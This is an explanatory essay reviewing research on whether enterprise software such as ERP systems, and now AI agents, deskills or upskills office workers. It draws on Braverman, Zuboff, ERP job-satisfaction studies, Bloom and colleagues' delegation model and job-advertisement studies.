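# What enterprise software adoption tells us about deskilling by AI agents

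## What do deskilling and upskilling mean in office work?

Deskilling is a loss of skill in work. Sociologists usually use the word when a job comes to need less skill than before, most often because an employer has divided the job up or brought in a machine. Other researchers use it when a person forgets how to do something. Upskilling is the reverse in both senses. The debate over whether technology causes deskilling or upskilling began with factory work and spread to office work with the first business computers. For several decades, the office technology under debate has mostly been software that pays suppliers, keeps customer records or assigns tasks. Companies are beginning to give some of the same work to AI agents, which can carry out a chain of office tasks on their own, so the debate now covers them too.

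### Braverman on cheap labour and control

Braverman (1974), a Marxist, made the best-known case for deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*. He argued that employers reorganise work, with or without new machines, so that they can hire lower-paid workers and control what those workers do. The point about pay goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Someone who does a whole task must be skilled enough for its hardest part, so the employer pays the skilled rate even for the easy parts. If the task is split up, the employer can give the easy parts to lower-paid workers. In a slaughterhouse that Braverman cites, work on the hide alone was divided into nine positions at eight different rates of pay.

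Braverman's account of control draws on Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management". A machinist in the 1880s decided for himself how fast to run the lathe, how deep to cut and when to regrind the tool. Taylor spent twenty-six years testing twelve such variables, put the results into a special slide rule, and made his machinists follow instructions worked out with it. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution, in which a few people in a planning office work out how to do the job and everyone else follows their method.

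Braverman thought office work was even easier to divide than factory work, because paper is easier to move than steel. A bookkeeper with a couple of juniors had once handled an order from the customer's letter to the ledger. In a large office, one clerk opened the mail, another cleared the customer's credit, another typed the invoice, and none of them handled the whole order. Clerks also sorted letters into standard types with ready-made answers and passed the few that needed thought to a higher grade of clerk. Later, one bank cut its bookkeeping staff from 600 to 150 within eighteen months of installing electronic bookkeeping machines, while its data-processing staff grew to 122. Another bank found its new encoding job so easy to learn that it lowered the job by three grades, reducing average pay from $68 a week to $53.

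Braverman blamed employers, not the computer, for deskilling office work. He thought the computer could have put the clerks' divided work back together, since it does in one run what a dozen people had done in pieces. But employers divided the work again, among analysts, programmers, operators and keypunch operators, each with their own pay scale. Showing that the technology could have supported skilled jobs doesn't refute Braverman, because his claim is about what employers will do with a technology.

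Braverman was arguing against a nearly opposite view. Clark Kerr, John Dunlop and their co-authors had written in 1960 that new technology requires rising levels of skill and responsibility, and the spread of high-school diplomas among office workers seemed to support them. Braverman replied that a beginner with a ninth-grade reading level could learn keypunching, which meant typing data onto punched cards, in a week or two. Employers still generally asked for a high-school diploma because they took it as a sign that the applicant would come to work reliably. This matters when using job advertisements as evidence, since the qualifications they list may not reflect the skills the work requires.

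In his introduction to the 1998 edition of Braverman's book, John Bellamy Foster records later critics' complaint that the book dwells on lost skills and neglects new ones. The complaint has some merit. Much of the evidence on office work comes from time-study manuals and studies of banks and insurers, which are better at showing how managers tried to change jobs than how many jobs actually changed that way.

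### Zuboff on automating and informating

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) gives a different account, based on years of watching offices and mills adopt computers. Software can automate work as factory machines did, so that the same process runs with less human labour. But her website explains that it also turns each action into information about the work, an effect for which she coined the verb "informate". A paper-mill worker who used to judge pulp by its feel and smell now reads figures on a screen. Many workers find the loss of that direct contact frightening. But the figures also include information that nobody could get by touch or smell, and a worker who learns to reason from them may come to understand the mill better than before. Zuboff called this ability to reason from data "intellective skill".

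She argues that whether workers get the chance to learn it depends on managers. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, quotes her finding that computers added no intellectual content to clerical tasks, because managers and designers had chosen to automate. They chose automation because the easiest way to justify the cost of a computer was by the wages it would save, and because a worker who could read the data might end up knowing more than the boss.

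Zuboff and Braverman therefore agree about much of what happened to clerks, but disagree about whether it had to happen. Braverman thought competition forces employers to buy skill as cheaply as they can. Zuboff thought it could also push them to develop skill, once a firm could survive only if its staff learned from the data. Her theory is famous but has been used rather little. Of 186 articles in leading information-systems journals that cited her book, Burton-Jones and his coders classed 153 as citing it only cursorily.

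### Four outcomes that can move separately

People disagree about deskilling partly because they measure different things. Job deskilling, which Braverman wrote about, is a fall in what someone must know and be able to do to hold a job.

A job can come to require less skill while the worker keeps the skill they had. Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, describes a bill collector who had spent more than ten years learning how to talk people into paying. His employer then brought in a system that assigned accounts at random, so he could no longer get to know any of them, and he felt that anyone could now do the job. He had not forgotten how to do it the old way. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, use the term skill erosion for the loss of the worker's own skill, and distinguish it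 from Braverman's deskilling, which is a deliberate management strategy. They also count cases where a skill never develops as erosion, but "missed skill formation" is a clearer term for these because the person has lost nothing. For example, a bank manager told Zuboff that new staff had no idea of the manual procedures. He said people were becoming more technically sophisticated but understood banking less well.

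Skill consists of declarative and procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge is knowing the facts about a task, such as definitions, rules and what a correct example looks like. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to carry out the task, and much of it is tacit. An accounts clerk may be able to recite every rule about paying suppliers and still be unable to find out why a particular invoice is wrong. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues count a decline in either kind as erosion, so a written test of the rules could miss a loss of procedural knowledge.

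Discretion is the range of decisions a worker may make without asking anyone. It is part of what Brey (1999) calls job autonomy, the control that workers have over their own work situation. A manager can quickly take away a worker's discretion without immediately changing the worker's ability.

The last outcome is an organisation's expertise, meaning what its people can do between them. This can grow while each person's own expertise shrinks. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of early farming societies, where specialisation made people more skilful as a group but less skilful individually.

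Suppose a firm installs software that picks the tax code for every purchase, and on the same day lets its clerks approve invoices of up to $5,000 without a manager's signature. The job now requires less skill, because the clerks no longer need to know the tax codes. But it gives them more discretion, and if asked whether they have more say in their work, they would truthfully answer yes. They still know what they knew the day before, though they may forget some of it after five years without practice. The firm's expertise will grow if it hires a tax specialist to maintain the rules, and shrink if it licenses the rules from a vendor and the last clerk who understood them retires.

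### What the software does

An enterprise system runs an organisation's standard processes on shared data. The largest kind is the ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, which joins finance, purchasing, stock, payroll and similar functions in one database with fixed workflows. When a warehouse worker records a delivery, the accounts office can see it at once.

A CRM (customer relationship management) system does a similar job for sales and service. It records dealings with customers and guides how staff handle them, for instance by prompting a salesperson to call a customer back.

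Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, direct, monitor or evaluate work in place of a human manager. Jarrahi notes in *In the Age of the Smart Artificial Intelligence* that some researchers see it as a revival of piecework and Taylor's methods. In practice, it overlaps with other kinds of software. The bill collectors' system in 1981 kept customer records and also used a programmed score to select which debtor came up next on the screen.

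An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a multi-step task by choosing and taking actions in other software, such as opening a record, writing an email or posting a payment. Unlike an ERP workflow, which follows steps someone set in advance, an agent works out at least some of the steps as it goes.

### One invoice, handled three ways

A buyer orders 100 chairs at $80 each, and the warehouse receives 96. The supplier bills the firm for 100 chairs at $82 each, or $8,200, but the firm owes only $7,680 for the 96 chairs at the agreed price. A three-way match, which compares the order, the delivery note and the invoice before the firm pays, should catch the overcharge.

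In a paper office, a clerk matches the three documents. At Ford, before the company redesigned the process, the accounts department had to match 14 items of data across them, according to Martin's summary of the case. Another summary, *Business Process Reengineering*, adds that the department spent most of its time on mismatches. In the chair example, the clerk has to decide whether the delivery note and the order describe the same model, and whether $2 a chair is worth a phone call. The clerk also has to find out what happened to the other four chairs, which may have been miscounted or broken. After a few years, a clerk knows which suppliers tend to overcharge.

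An ERP system does the comparing itself. It measures each discrepancy against a tolerance that the firm has set and shows a warning icon when the discrepancy is too large, as Microsoft's *Set up Accounts payable invoice matching validation* explains. The firm can also require approval before anyone posts an invoice with discrepancies. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* assigns that setting to the accounts payable manager or accounting manager. If the tolerance is 3 per cent on price and zero on quantity, the missing chairs become an exception, a case that the software cannot settle by its normal route and passes to a person, so the clerk still rings the warehouse. The extra $2 is only 2.5 per cent and raises no warning. If the clerk corrects only the quantity, the firm pays $7,872, which is $192 too much. A manager decided that such a difference was acceptable by filling in a settings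 page once for all future invoices. This is Braverman's split between conception and execution on a very small scale.

Now suppose the firm adds an agent and lets it resolve exceptions too. The agent searches the warehouse log and finds that four chairs are on back order. It emails the supplier for a corrected invoice, matches the new one and posts the payment. The clerk sees a line in a list of resolved cases, and works on a case only when the agent hands it over.

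| Judgement | By hand | ERP rule | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the documents describe the same goods? | Clerk, on every invoice | Software; clerk on exceptions | Agent; clerk on cases passed up |
| How large a difference is worth chasing? | Clerk | Manager, in advance; clerk above the tolerance | Manager, in advance; agent above the tolerance |
| Why do the documents disagree? | Clerk | Clerk, on exceptions | Agent; clerk on cases passed up |
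| What should the supplier or warehouse do about it? | Clerk | Clerk, on exceptions | Agent; clerk on cases passed up |
| Is someone else's explanation of a mismatch believable? | Clerk, when the warehouse or supplier gives one | Clerk, on exceptions | Clerk, if the clerk checks the agent's work |

The clerk in the last column may still have the title, the pay and the formal authority to overrule the agent, but now gets almost no practice at doing the work.

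### What each side predicts

If Braverman is right, a firm that adopts such software will fill the clerk's job at a lower grade and train people for it in less time, while a small group of specialists takes over decisions about tolerances and exceptions. Because he predicted some gains for the specialists, those gains aren't evidence against him, but a large number of ordinary clerks moving into work that takes longer to learn would be.

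The upskilling side expects software to take the easy invoices and leave the hard ones, so that the remaining job needs more knowledge than the old one did. This may well be true, but the share of skilled jobs can also rise without anyone learning anything. If nine of ten clerks do simple matching and one handles disputes, removing eight of the nine raises that share from a tenth to a half. Studies that follow the same people or tasks through the change are therefore better evidence than comparisons of the office's staff before and after. Diplomas are also weak evidence, for the reason Braverman gave.

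Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* describes two possible futures. In one, the machine takes over critical judgement and the staff grow dependent and cynical. In the other, managers build a workforce able to exercise that judgement over the machines. If she is right, jobs at two firms with the same software should differ depending on who may see the data and who gets the training. Wide differences of that kind would count against Braverman's view that the market leaves employers little choice, while finding that clerks' jobs come out much the same wherever the software is used, however managers behave, would count against Zuboff's.

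Job grades and advertisements don't measure how a clerk's own ability changes. The direct test of skill erosion is to take the software away for a day and give the clerk the three documents. Clerks who have stopped resolving exceptions may still be able to resolve them as well as they used to. If so, there is much less reason to worry about erosion, even if Braverman is right about the jobs.

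## What did ERP systems do to users' jobs and decision authority?

The researchers who have followed employees most closely through the arrival of an ERP system gave them questionnaires about their jobs before the switch and again some months after it. The answers show how much variety, pressure and say employees felt they had at work. The researchers did not test employees' skills or take the software away to see what people could still do without it. Economists have instead studied how much authority head offices give to local managers once a firm has an ERP system.

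### Questionnaires before and after the switch

Morris and Venkatesh (2010), in *Job Characteristics and Job Satisfaction*, followed 2,794 employees of a telecommunications firm for twelve months as the firm introduced an ERP system. People are usually more satisfied with jobs that have more skill variety (how many different skills the job calls for), autonomy, and feedback (how clearly people can tell whether they are doing the job well). Morris and Venkatesh found that the ERP system changed how strongly each of these three features correlated with job satisfaction.

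This finding is about the link between autonomy and satisfaction, and doesn't show whether the jobs gained or lost autonomy. Suppose that before the switch, employees who reported one more point of autonomy than their colleagues also reported half a point more satisfaction, and that a year later the difference in satisfaction was only a quarter of a point. The link would have weakened, but average autonomy could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

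Venkatesh and Goyal (2022), in *Impact of an Enterprise System Implementation on Job Outcomes*, compared how employees rated the scope of their jobs (roughly, how broad the work was and how much say it gave them) before and after the switch. They too had data on 2,794 employees of a telecommunications firm over twelve months, so they probably used the same survey, and the two papers shouldn't count as evidence from two firms. The change in scope affected both performance and satisfaction, but the relationships were not linear. Their explanation is that people judge the new job against the old one. A further increase in scope may therefore help someone less than the first, and losing some scope may hurt more than gaining the same amount helps. Averages can also hide these changes, because if half the clerks' jobs widened and the other half narrowed, the average change would be about zero even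 though nearly every job had changed.

Bala and Venkatesh (2013), in *Changes in Employees' Job Characteristics During an Enterprise System Implementation*, studied 281 employees at one organisation and 141 at another. They focused on the shakedown phase, the unsettled period just after a system goes live. Employees rated their job demands and their job control, which is close to discretion, once before the new software arrived and twice afterwards.

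Ratings of both job demands and job control changed across the three surveys. When Bala and Venkatesh held the average ratings constant, their statistical model fitted the answers much worse. The chi-square statistic, which measures misfit, rose by 283 for demands and by 84 for control, when a rise of about 6 would have been enough to reject the hypothesis of no change. But this test doesn't show whether control rose or fell, since either would worsen the fit. The ratings also didn't change at a steady pace, so a rating from the shakedown phase may be a poor guide to the settled job. For example, a buyer who can't find the right screen in the third week has lost some control over the work, but this is not the kind of loss Braverman meant.

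Bala and Venkatesh also found that the changes depended on how complex, rigid and radically new employees found the work process that came with the software. Those perceptions depended in turn on the technology, including how far employees thought the firm could customise and reconfigure it. This gives some support to Zuboff's view that managers' choices matter, because the people who configure an ERP system largely decide how rigid the process will be.

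All three papers share an author, Venkatesh, and together they probably cover three organisations. The bigger limitation is that they rely on employees' ratings. A clerk who has just learned forty new screens may correctly say that the job uses more skills than before, while gradually forgetting how to settle a disputed invoice. The questionnaire would miss that loss. Ratings of job demands don't measure skill either, since an easily learned job like keypunching can still be demanding. And none of these ratings show what the employer would require of the next person hired. Job advertisements are a better source for that, though an imperfect one.

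### Buyers, HR assistants and a government agency

*Knowledge Worker Behavioral Responses and Job Outcomes* (Hornyak, 2012), a doctoral dissertation, is the closest of these studies to procurement. It followed professional buyers at a multinational paper company with about 300 manufacturing sites. The company made them use a new sourcing system, partly to make their work more consistent and partly to improve its oversight of their projects. Hornyak surveyed the buyers before training, just after it, and again after six and twelve months of use. The analyses of how the system affected the buyers use data from 125 of the 141 people he approached.

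Everyone had to use the system, but they used it in very different ways. One buyer might work from a spreadsheet and type the results into the system just before a reporting deadline, while another might rely on its standard templates and negotiation tools throughout. Hornyak therefore measured two fuller kinds of use, one for selecting suppliers and one for managing them afterwards. He found that fuller use could benefit the buyers, but that features of their work could cancel some of the benefit. He examined how much a buyer's work depended on other people's and whether similar projects recurred.

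These benefits were job satisfaction, job performance and better access to credible information. Hornyak did not check whether a buyer could still run a negotiation without the templates. But his distinction between kinds of use matters for skill erosion, because the buyer with the spreadsheet still practises the old method every day, while the buyer with the templates may not. Two people in the same department, both required to use the same software, could end up with quite different abilities. Comparing firms with and without ERP systems would miss this difference.

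Hornyak also mentions Lumber Liquidators, an American flooring retailer whose chief executive attributed a 45 per cent fall in quarterly earnings in 2010 to productivity lost in moving from a flexible system to a more structured one. He added that the company had not seen a few things unique to its business well in advance. This is only an executive's explanation of a bad quarter, but it suggests that some of the firm's expertise lay in knowing how to adapt the old software, and that nobody had written this down.

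The nearest case to ordinary administrative work is that of HR assistants in the Dutch hospitality industry. *ERP-systems and job content* (Benders, Schouteten and Aoulad el Kadi, 2009) assessed their jobs with an expert rating method and a questionnaire. The employer wanted to decentralise, and the ERP system allowed this, since whoever configures it can authorise local staff to do tasks that head office used to do. Yet the assistants did not necessarily get more freedom to make decisions. Benders and colleagues attribute this partly to the ERP system, which standardised more procedures and required more data entry, and partly to how the organisation happened to divide tasks among jobs.

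This is a single case, but it fits neither Braverman's account nor Zuboff's well. The employer was not trying to take decisions away from its clerks, though Braverman would have expected it to. Zuboff's account implies that managers who want local staff to decide more can arrange it, but here the policy was not enough, because the required fields in a data-entry form can take away authority that a policy grants.

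Employees can also take back discretion. *Enacting Integrated Information Technology* (Boudreau and Robey, 2005) studied a large government agency after it had installed an ERP system. At first, users avoided the system as much as they could. Later they used it, but worked around its restrictions in ways its designers had not intended. *A Temporally Situated Self-Agency Theory of Information Technology Reinvention* (Nevo, Nevo and Pinsonneault, 2016) gives examples. The designers expected people to enter data as events happened, but users saved it up and entered it in batches, as they had with the old system. They kept printing records that were supposed to stay on screen, and found a way around the security feature that logged them out when they were idle. When they couldn't change the amount on a purchase order line, they added another line to correct the total.

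That last trick takes some knowledge of both purchasing and the software. Users learned this new skill, which no job description would list, by improvising, with encouragement from project leaders, colleagues and more expert "power users". So the agency's staff were neither passive nor obviously less skilled than before. Their use of the system also changed over time, which is another reason to be careful with a survey that stops after a year.

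Workarounds aren't always a good use of discretion, however. Nevo and colleagues also summarise a study of NASA's enterprise system, where project managers could not track the money they were responsible for until they had a separate web-based tool, which seems a reasonable fix. But other users found the system too complex and got round its demand for accurate, detailed information, leaving compliance to quality control. In both organisations, a list of users' software permissions would have been a poor guide to who was really making decisions.

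### Why a firm moves decisions up or down

A firm that installs an ERP system has to settle, on purpose or by default, who makes which decisions. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) models this choice as a question of who should know what, building on an earlier model by Garicano.

Line up all the types of problem that a worker might meet, from the most common to the rarest, on a scale from 0 to 1. The worker learns to solve the problems up to some point *z* and asks a manager about the rest. Learning the whole scale would cost *a*, so learning up to *z* costs *az*. Each question takes up an amount *h* of a manager's time, and a manager costs *k*, counting both the wage and what it costs the manager to know the answers. Each question therefore costs *hk*. Write *f(z)* for how often the problem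 at point *z* comes up, and *F(z)* for the share of all cases that fall below that point. For each worker, the firm wants to make this total as small as possible:

*az + hk(1 − F(z))*

Teaching the worker one more type of problem costs *a* and saves *hk* multiplied by how often that problem comes up. Common problems are worth teaching and very rare ones aren't. The firm should stop where the cost and the saving are equal:

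*f(z) = a/(hk)*

Economists call the result management by exception, because workers deal with the routine and managers with the exceptions. (Here an exception goes from a worker to a manager, not from software to a worker.)

As an illustration, let *f(z) = 2(1 − z)*, so that problems become steadily less frequent along the scale, and let *k* = 0.8, *a* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.5. Then *hk* is 0.4, and the firm stops teaching where *f(z)* = 0.5, which gives *z* = 0.75. The worker knows three quarters of the types of problem, and because these are the most common types, only about 6 per cent of cases reach the manager.

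| Illustrative case | Point where the worker stops (*z*) | Cases that go to the manager | Spending on the worker's learning (*az*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 6.25% | 0.15 |
| Learning costs half as much | 0.875 | 1.6% | 0.0875 |
| Asking costs half as much | 0.5 | 25% | 0.10 |

Two technologies bought from the same IT budget can have opposite effects on workers' authority. If a technology makes learning easier, workers handle more themselves and ask for help less. If it makes asking easier, the firm can save on training by letting workers ask more often, and they handle less themselves. Bloom and colleagues put ERP systems in the first group and company data networks in the second.

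In their example, a fire shuts down the filter supplier of a factory that makes exhausts. With an ERP system, the plant manager can look up the filters in stock, the work in progress and the waiting orders, and see which customers will run short first. The manager can then reschedule production and look for another supplier without waiting for head office to work it out.

The last column of the table complicates any claim of upskilling. When learning costs half as much, the worker decides more cases, but the firm spends less on the worker's knowledge. The model uses one number, *z*, for both a worker's knowledge and authority, but in a real office the two can differ. A manager who looks up answers on a screen can settle more problems than before without knowing any more, and might be stuck when the system is down.

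### The evidence from 948 manufacturers

Bloom and colleagues tested the model on manufacturers with between 100 and 5,000 employees. In the summer of 2006 their interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office's permission. They also asked how much say the managers had, relative to head office, in three other decisions: hiring a shop-floor worker, introducing a new product, and sales and marketing. The interviewers did not know how well each firm was performing, and the managers did not know that anyone was scoring their answers. Bloom and colleagues combined the four answers into one score and matched the scores to a commercial database of firms' software, which gave them a sample of 948 firms in the United States and seven European countries. About 36 per cent of these firms had an ERP system.

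In the 2010 working paper, plant managers at firms with an ERP system scored between 0.10 and 0.12 standard deviations higher on authority than those at similar firms without one. Those at firms with a data network scored lower by about the same amount. The journal version, *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, reports the same pattern. The opposite signs are the most persuasive part of the result, because firms that have one technology tend to have the other. If the pattern simply reflected modern, well-run firms both buying software and trusting their managers, both technologies would be associated with more authority.

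The ERP effect is small, though. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.12 standard deviations would move a plant manager from the middle of the ranking to about the 55th percentile. Bloom and colleagues consider the effect substantial. They calculate that raising the share of firms with an ERP system by 22 percentage points would increase plant managers' authority as much as raising the share of graduates in the workforce by about a quarter.

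Causation could also run the other way, if firms that already delegate a lot are more or less inclined to buy an ERP system. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company, SAP, has its headquarters, to predict whether it had an ERP system. New technology tends to spread outwards from where it began, so firms near Walldorf should be more likely to have an ERP system for reasons unrelated to how much they delegate. They restricted this analysis to 161 firms in continental Europe that did not belong to multinationals. With each doubling of the distance, the chance of having an ERP system fell by about 15 percentage points, against an average of 45 per cent.

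Bloom and colleagues estimated the effect of ERP using only the differences in adoption that distance could explain. They found that an ERP system raises a plant manager's authority by 1.9 standard deviations, or by 1.6 when they allowed for networks in a similar way. An ordinary comparison of the same 161 firms gives 0.15. They suggest that data errors and reverse causation made the ordinary estimates too low. But an effect of 1.9 would move a plant manager from the median to about the 97th percentile of authority, which is hard to believe of any software. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 3.7. Distance is a rather weak predictor of having an ERP system, since their figures imply an F-statistic of about 7 and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10.

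Distance from Walldorf better predicts adoption of SAP's own software, with an F-statistic of about 12, and does not predict adoption of other companies' ERP systems. This makes it less likely that firms near Walldorf are simply more inclined to adopt software. They might still delegate more for some other reason, although the result held when Bloom and colleagues controlled for regional income and population density. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

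The reason for the effect is also in some doubt. Head office may let plant managers decide more because the managers now know more, as the model assumes, or because head office can now monitor them. A firm that can measure a manager's output can also pay bonuses for it and leave the manager alone, so Bloom and colleagues checked whether bonuses explained the result. Allowing for them barely changed the estimate. But this check does not rule out that head office delegates decisions because it can see every order and step in if it dislikes one. Plant managers would then have more formal authority but perhaps less control in practice.

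### Why a plant manager's gain may not reach the clerks

In this study, authority over investment, hiring, products and marketing moved from head office to plant managers. Accounts clerks never made these decisions, so the shift could have left their jobs unchanged.

It could also make the clerk's job smaller. In the full three-level model, a technology that makes it easier for managers to know things reduces the authority of the workers below them, because a better-informed manager is easier to consult. In the illustrative example, if *k*, which measures how hard it is for the manager to know things, falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the point at which the worker stops and asks falls from 0.75 to about 0.67. Bloom and colleagues did estimate a negative effect of ERP systems on workers' authority, but it was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. Their data also covered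 factory-floor workers rather than clerks. Plant managers reported whether these workers mostly decided the pace of work and who did which task, and they did so in only about 8 per cent of firms.

Some software seemed to give workers more authority. In firms with programs that help workers design parts and control machine tools, workers were about 5 percentage points more likely to decide both the pace and the division of the work. Only about one firm in forty had such programs, so this result rests on few cases, but it fits the model because the programs gave information to the workers themselves. A clerk who can see a delivery as soon as the warehouse records it has gained something similar from an ERP system. But the same system can also send a disputed invoice to a manager for approval in one click. That makes asking easier, which in the model shrinks the clerk's range. Bloom and colleagues'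 evidence that ERP systems mainly provide information came from a survey of IT managers at 431 German and Polish firms. The survey didn't ask what ERP did for clerks, but about three quarters of the managers agreed that it gave top management more and better information, while only about a third agreed that it sped up communication from top management to employees.

An ERP system also does some of the clerk's work, as in the three-way match, and Bloom and colleagues work out what their model implies when software automates tasks. The software takes over the most common problems. The worker still turns to a manager at the same point, because automating the easy cases doesn't make it more worthwhile to teach the worker a rare one. The worker therefore handles a smaller share of the problems, while the manager's share stays the same. Bloom and colleagues reject automation as an explanation for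 their own results because it would have reduced plant managers' authority, not raised it. That is a fair argument about plant managers, but matching invoices is the sort of task that software does automate.

In the illustrative example, the clerk at first handles about 94 per cent of cases and the manager 6 per cent. If software takes over the more common half of the problem types, it handles 75 per cent of cases, leaving about 19 per cent for the clerk and the same 6 per cent for the manager. The clerk's remaining cases are all of the rarer types, so the clerk may well say that the work has become harder, as the upskilling side predicts. But the clerk now deals with only a quarter of the problem types, down from three quarters.

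Whether the job also requires less knowledge depends on how people learn. If a clerk can learn the rarer problems without first learning the common ones, the firm can cut training and the job has been deskilled, even if each case feels hard. Bloom and colleagues note, when explaining a different assumption, that people may have to learn the easy tasks first. In that case, a new clerk still needs to know everything clerks needed to know before, but will practice only a third of it.

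## Did office software raise or lower the skills employers ask for?

Job advertisements list what employers want a new clerk to know. If software has made the job easier to learn, employers can ask for less education and experience than before, as Braverman would expect. If only the harder work is left, they should ask for more. Economists checked this with millions of American job advertisements and found that employers mostly asked for more. A study of firms in Chile seems to show the opposite, but the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

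### The same job, advertised with more software

Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, studied online advertisements from 2007 and 2010–2016 for US office and administrative support jobs, such as secretary, billing clerk and dispatcher. Burning Glass Technologies had collected the advertisements from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. More than eight million of the advertisements named the employer.

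Dillender and Forsythe counted the types of software each job advertisement mentioned. Their list included ERP, CRM and procurement systems, but the most common entries were office programs such as Word and Excel. The average advertisement for a bookkeeping or accounting clerk mentioned 0.7 programs in 2007 and 1.6 in 2016.

Comparing all the advertisements at once would be misleading, because a law firm may want both more software and more education than a warehouse does. Dillender and Forsythe therefore also compared advertisements for the same job title at the same firm in the same area, using 5.3 million advertisements for jobs that firms had posted more than once. If a firm advertised for an accounts assistant in 2011 and again in 2015, for example, and the second advertisement mentioned one more program, this comparison would show what else the firm had started to ask for.

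An advertisement that asked for one more program was 2.8 percentage points more likely to specify some level of education, which about 61 per cent of these advertisements did. It was also 3 points more likely to ask for experience, and asked for about six weeks more on average. Among advertisements that specified education, the share asking for a college degree rose by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points when Dillender and Forsythe compared advertisements across different firms and job titles. So most of the link between software and degrees comes from employers who want graduates also tending to want software, rather than from particular jobs changing.

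The tasks in the advertisements changed too. The table shows how the number of tasks of each kind changed when an advertisement for the same job mentioned one more program.

| Kind of task | Change, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| Analysis, planning and similar | +11.1% |
| Writing | +8.8% |
| Accounting and finance | +8.7% |
| Basic administration, such as typing and data entry | +5.8% |
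| Routine accounting, such as billing and payroll | +1.0% |
| Purchasing, contracts and logistics | −5.1% |
| Sales and customer service | −6.6% |

Employers added harder tasks and still asked for typing. Dillender and Forsythe think that firms were handing some of the work of accountants and paralegals down to better-qualified support staff. This is plausible, but some of their categories are loose. "Accounting and finance" includes accounts payable, which is ordinary clerical work. "Writing" includes "word processing", which an employer might add just because it wants someone who can use Word. Purchasing and contract tasks also fell, which suggests that procurement jobs may not have broadened in the same way.

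The size of these effects depends a lot on the method. An earlier version of the paper, *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2019), did not control for the length of the advertisement, and longer advertisements tend to mention more of everything. Across all the advertisements, one more program raised the chance of an education requirement by 6 percentage points in that version, but by 1.6 points in the 2022 version, which controls for length.

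Dillender and Forsythe also followed firms that had not mentioned software for any office job in 2007 or 2010 until they first did. These firms' demand for education rose sharply that year and was still higher two years later. But it had already risen a little beforehand, and Dillender and Forsythe accept that the software may not have caused the increase. Better-educated applicants could have made it easier for firms both to adopt software and to add harder tasks.

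### Fewer office jobs, with more graduates in them

Employers may not get the kind of workers they advertise for, so Dillender and Forsythe used census surveys to see who held office jobs in each local labour market and what they earned.

They predicted each area's software use from its mix of industries in 2000 and how often job advertisements elsewhere in the country mentioned software for the occupations in those industries. A town with many law and accounting offices in 2000 would therefore have high predicted use, whatever its employers did later. They used this prediction because a local slump could affect both software use and jobs, which would distort a direct comparison between areas, but local employers controlled neither of the factors behind the prediction. Bloom and colleagues used distance from Walldorf for the same purpose.

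A one-standard-deviation increase in software use reduced office support jobs' share of all employment by about 1.1 percentage points, from about 13 per cent. It raised the share of office support workers with a college degree by 2.8 points, from about 15 per cent. It also raised graduates' earnings in these jobs by about 3.5 per cent. Non-graduates' earnings fell by an estimated 1.8 per cent, but this could be due to chance.

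In a hypothetical town with 1,000 workers, 130 work in office support, about 20 with degrees and 110 without. If total employment stays the same, these estimates imply that the town will end up with about 119 office support workers, 21 with degrees and 98 without. The office support staff would then be better educated on average, but almost entirely because it would have twelve fewer workers without degrees.

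These local results are shakier than the results from advertisements. When Dillender and Forsythe allowed for the rising number of graduates in the local population, the 2.8-point increase shrank to about 1 point. They also compared changes over two longer periods, 2007 to 2012 and 2012 to 2016. Neither the fall in office jobs nor the rise in graduates was statistically significant in that comparison, and one of the two estimates for graduates was slightly negative. Dillender and Forsythe describe these results as similar but less precise, which seems too favorable a description of the graduate results. In the 2019 version of their paper, they concluded that wages per head of population had risen, but in the 2022 version they concluded that the change was indistinguishable from zero.

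### Complex software in Chilean firms

Almeida, Fernandes and Viollaz (2017), in *Does the Adoption of Complex Software Impact Employment Composition*, used a survey of 1,852 Chilean firms in 2007 and 2013. They defined complex software as packages for managing clients, production or the whole business, which are closer to ERP and CRM systems than to Word. These packages can plan production levels or work out prices, tasks that engineers and other professionals used to do.

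To separate the effect of the software from other changes in the firms, they predicted each firm's adoption from the share of households in its region that used a computer, combined with how heavily its industry relied on telecommunications. They estimated that adopting complex software reduced the share of skilled production workers in a firm by 58 percentage points and raised the share of unskilled production workers by 61 points. Firms also relied more on routine and manual tasks and less on abstract ones, such as solving problems.

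These estimates are too large to take literally. Skilled production workers made up only 23 per cent of the average firm's employees in 2007, so that share could not have fallen by 58 percentage points. Only a quarter of the firms changed their use of complex software, and slightly more of those firms stopped using it than started. The direction of the effect is more believable, since it held up in most of the checks that Almeida and colleagues made.

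The finding about tasks adds little to the finding about workers. Almeida and colleagues gave each of four occupational groups a fixed score for routine, manual and abstract work, and averaged the scores for each firm, weighted by how many people it had in each group. A firm that hired more unskilled workers would get a higher routine score even if nobody's job had changed. Their unskilled group also included software support and IT service workers, whom many employers would call skilled.

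There is also no good evidence that firms got rid of skilled workers. Their number did not change significantly, while the number of unskilled production workers rose. The skilled share of a workforce can fall without any skilled worker losing their job. If a firm with two skilled workers out of ten buys new software, grows and hires five unskilled workers, its skilled share falls from 20 per cent to 13 per cent. The number of administrative workers also seems to have risen, though the evidence is weaker. The published version, *Software Adoption, Employment Composition, and the Skill Content of Occupations* (Almeida, Fernandes and Viollaz, 2020), describes the overall shift as being from professional and technical workers towards administrative and unskilled ones.

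### Why the two studies disagree

Almeida and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of software. A word processor saves a secretary from retyping a letter, whereas a planning package may make the planner's decision. This could well explain part of the difference. But Dillender and Forsythe counted an ERP system and a spreadsheet as one program each, so their results can't show whether employers who adopted ERP systems asked for more skill or less.

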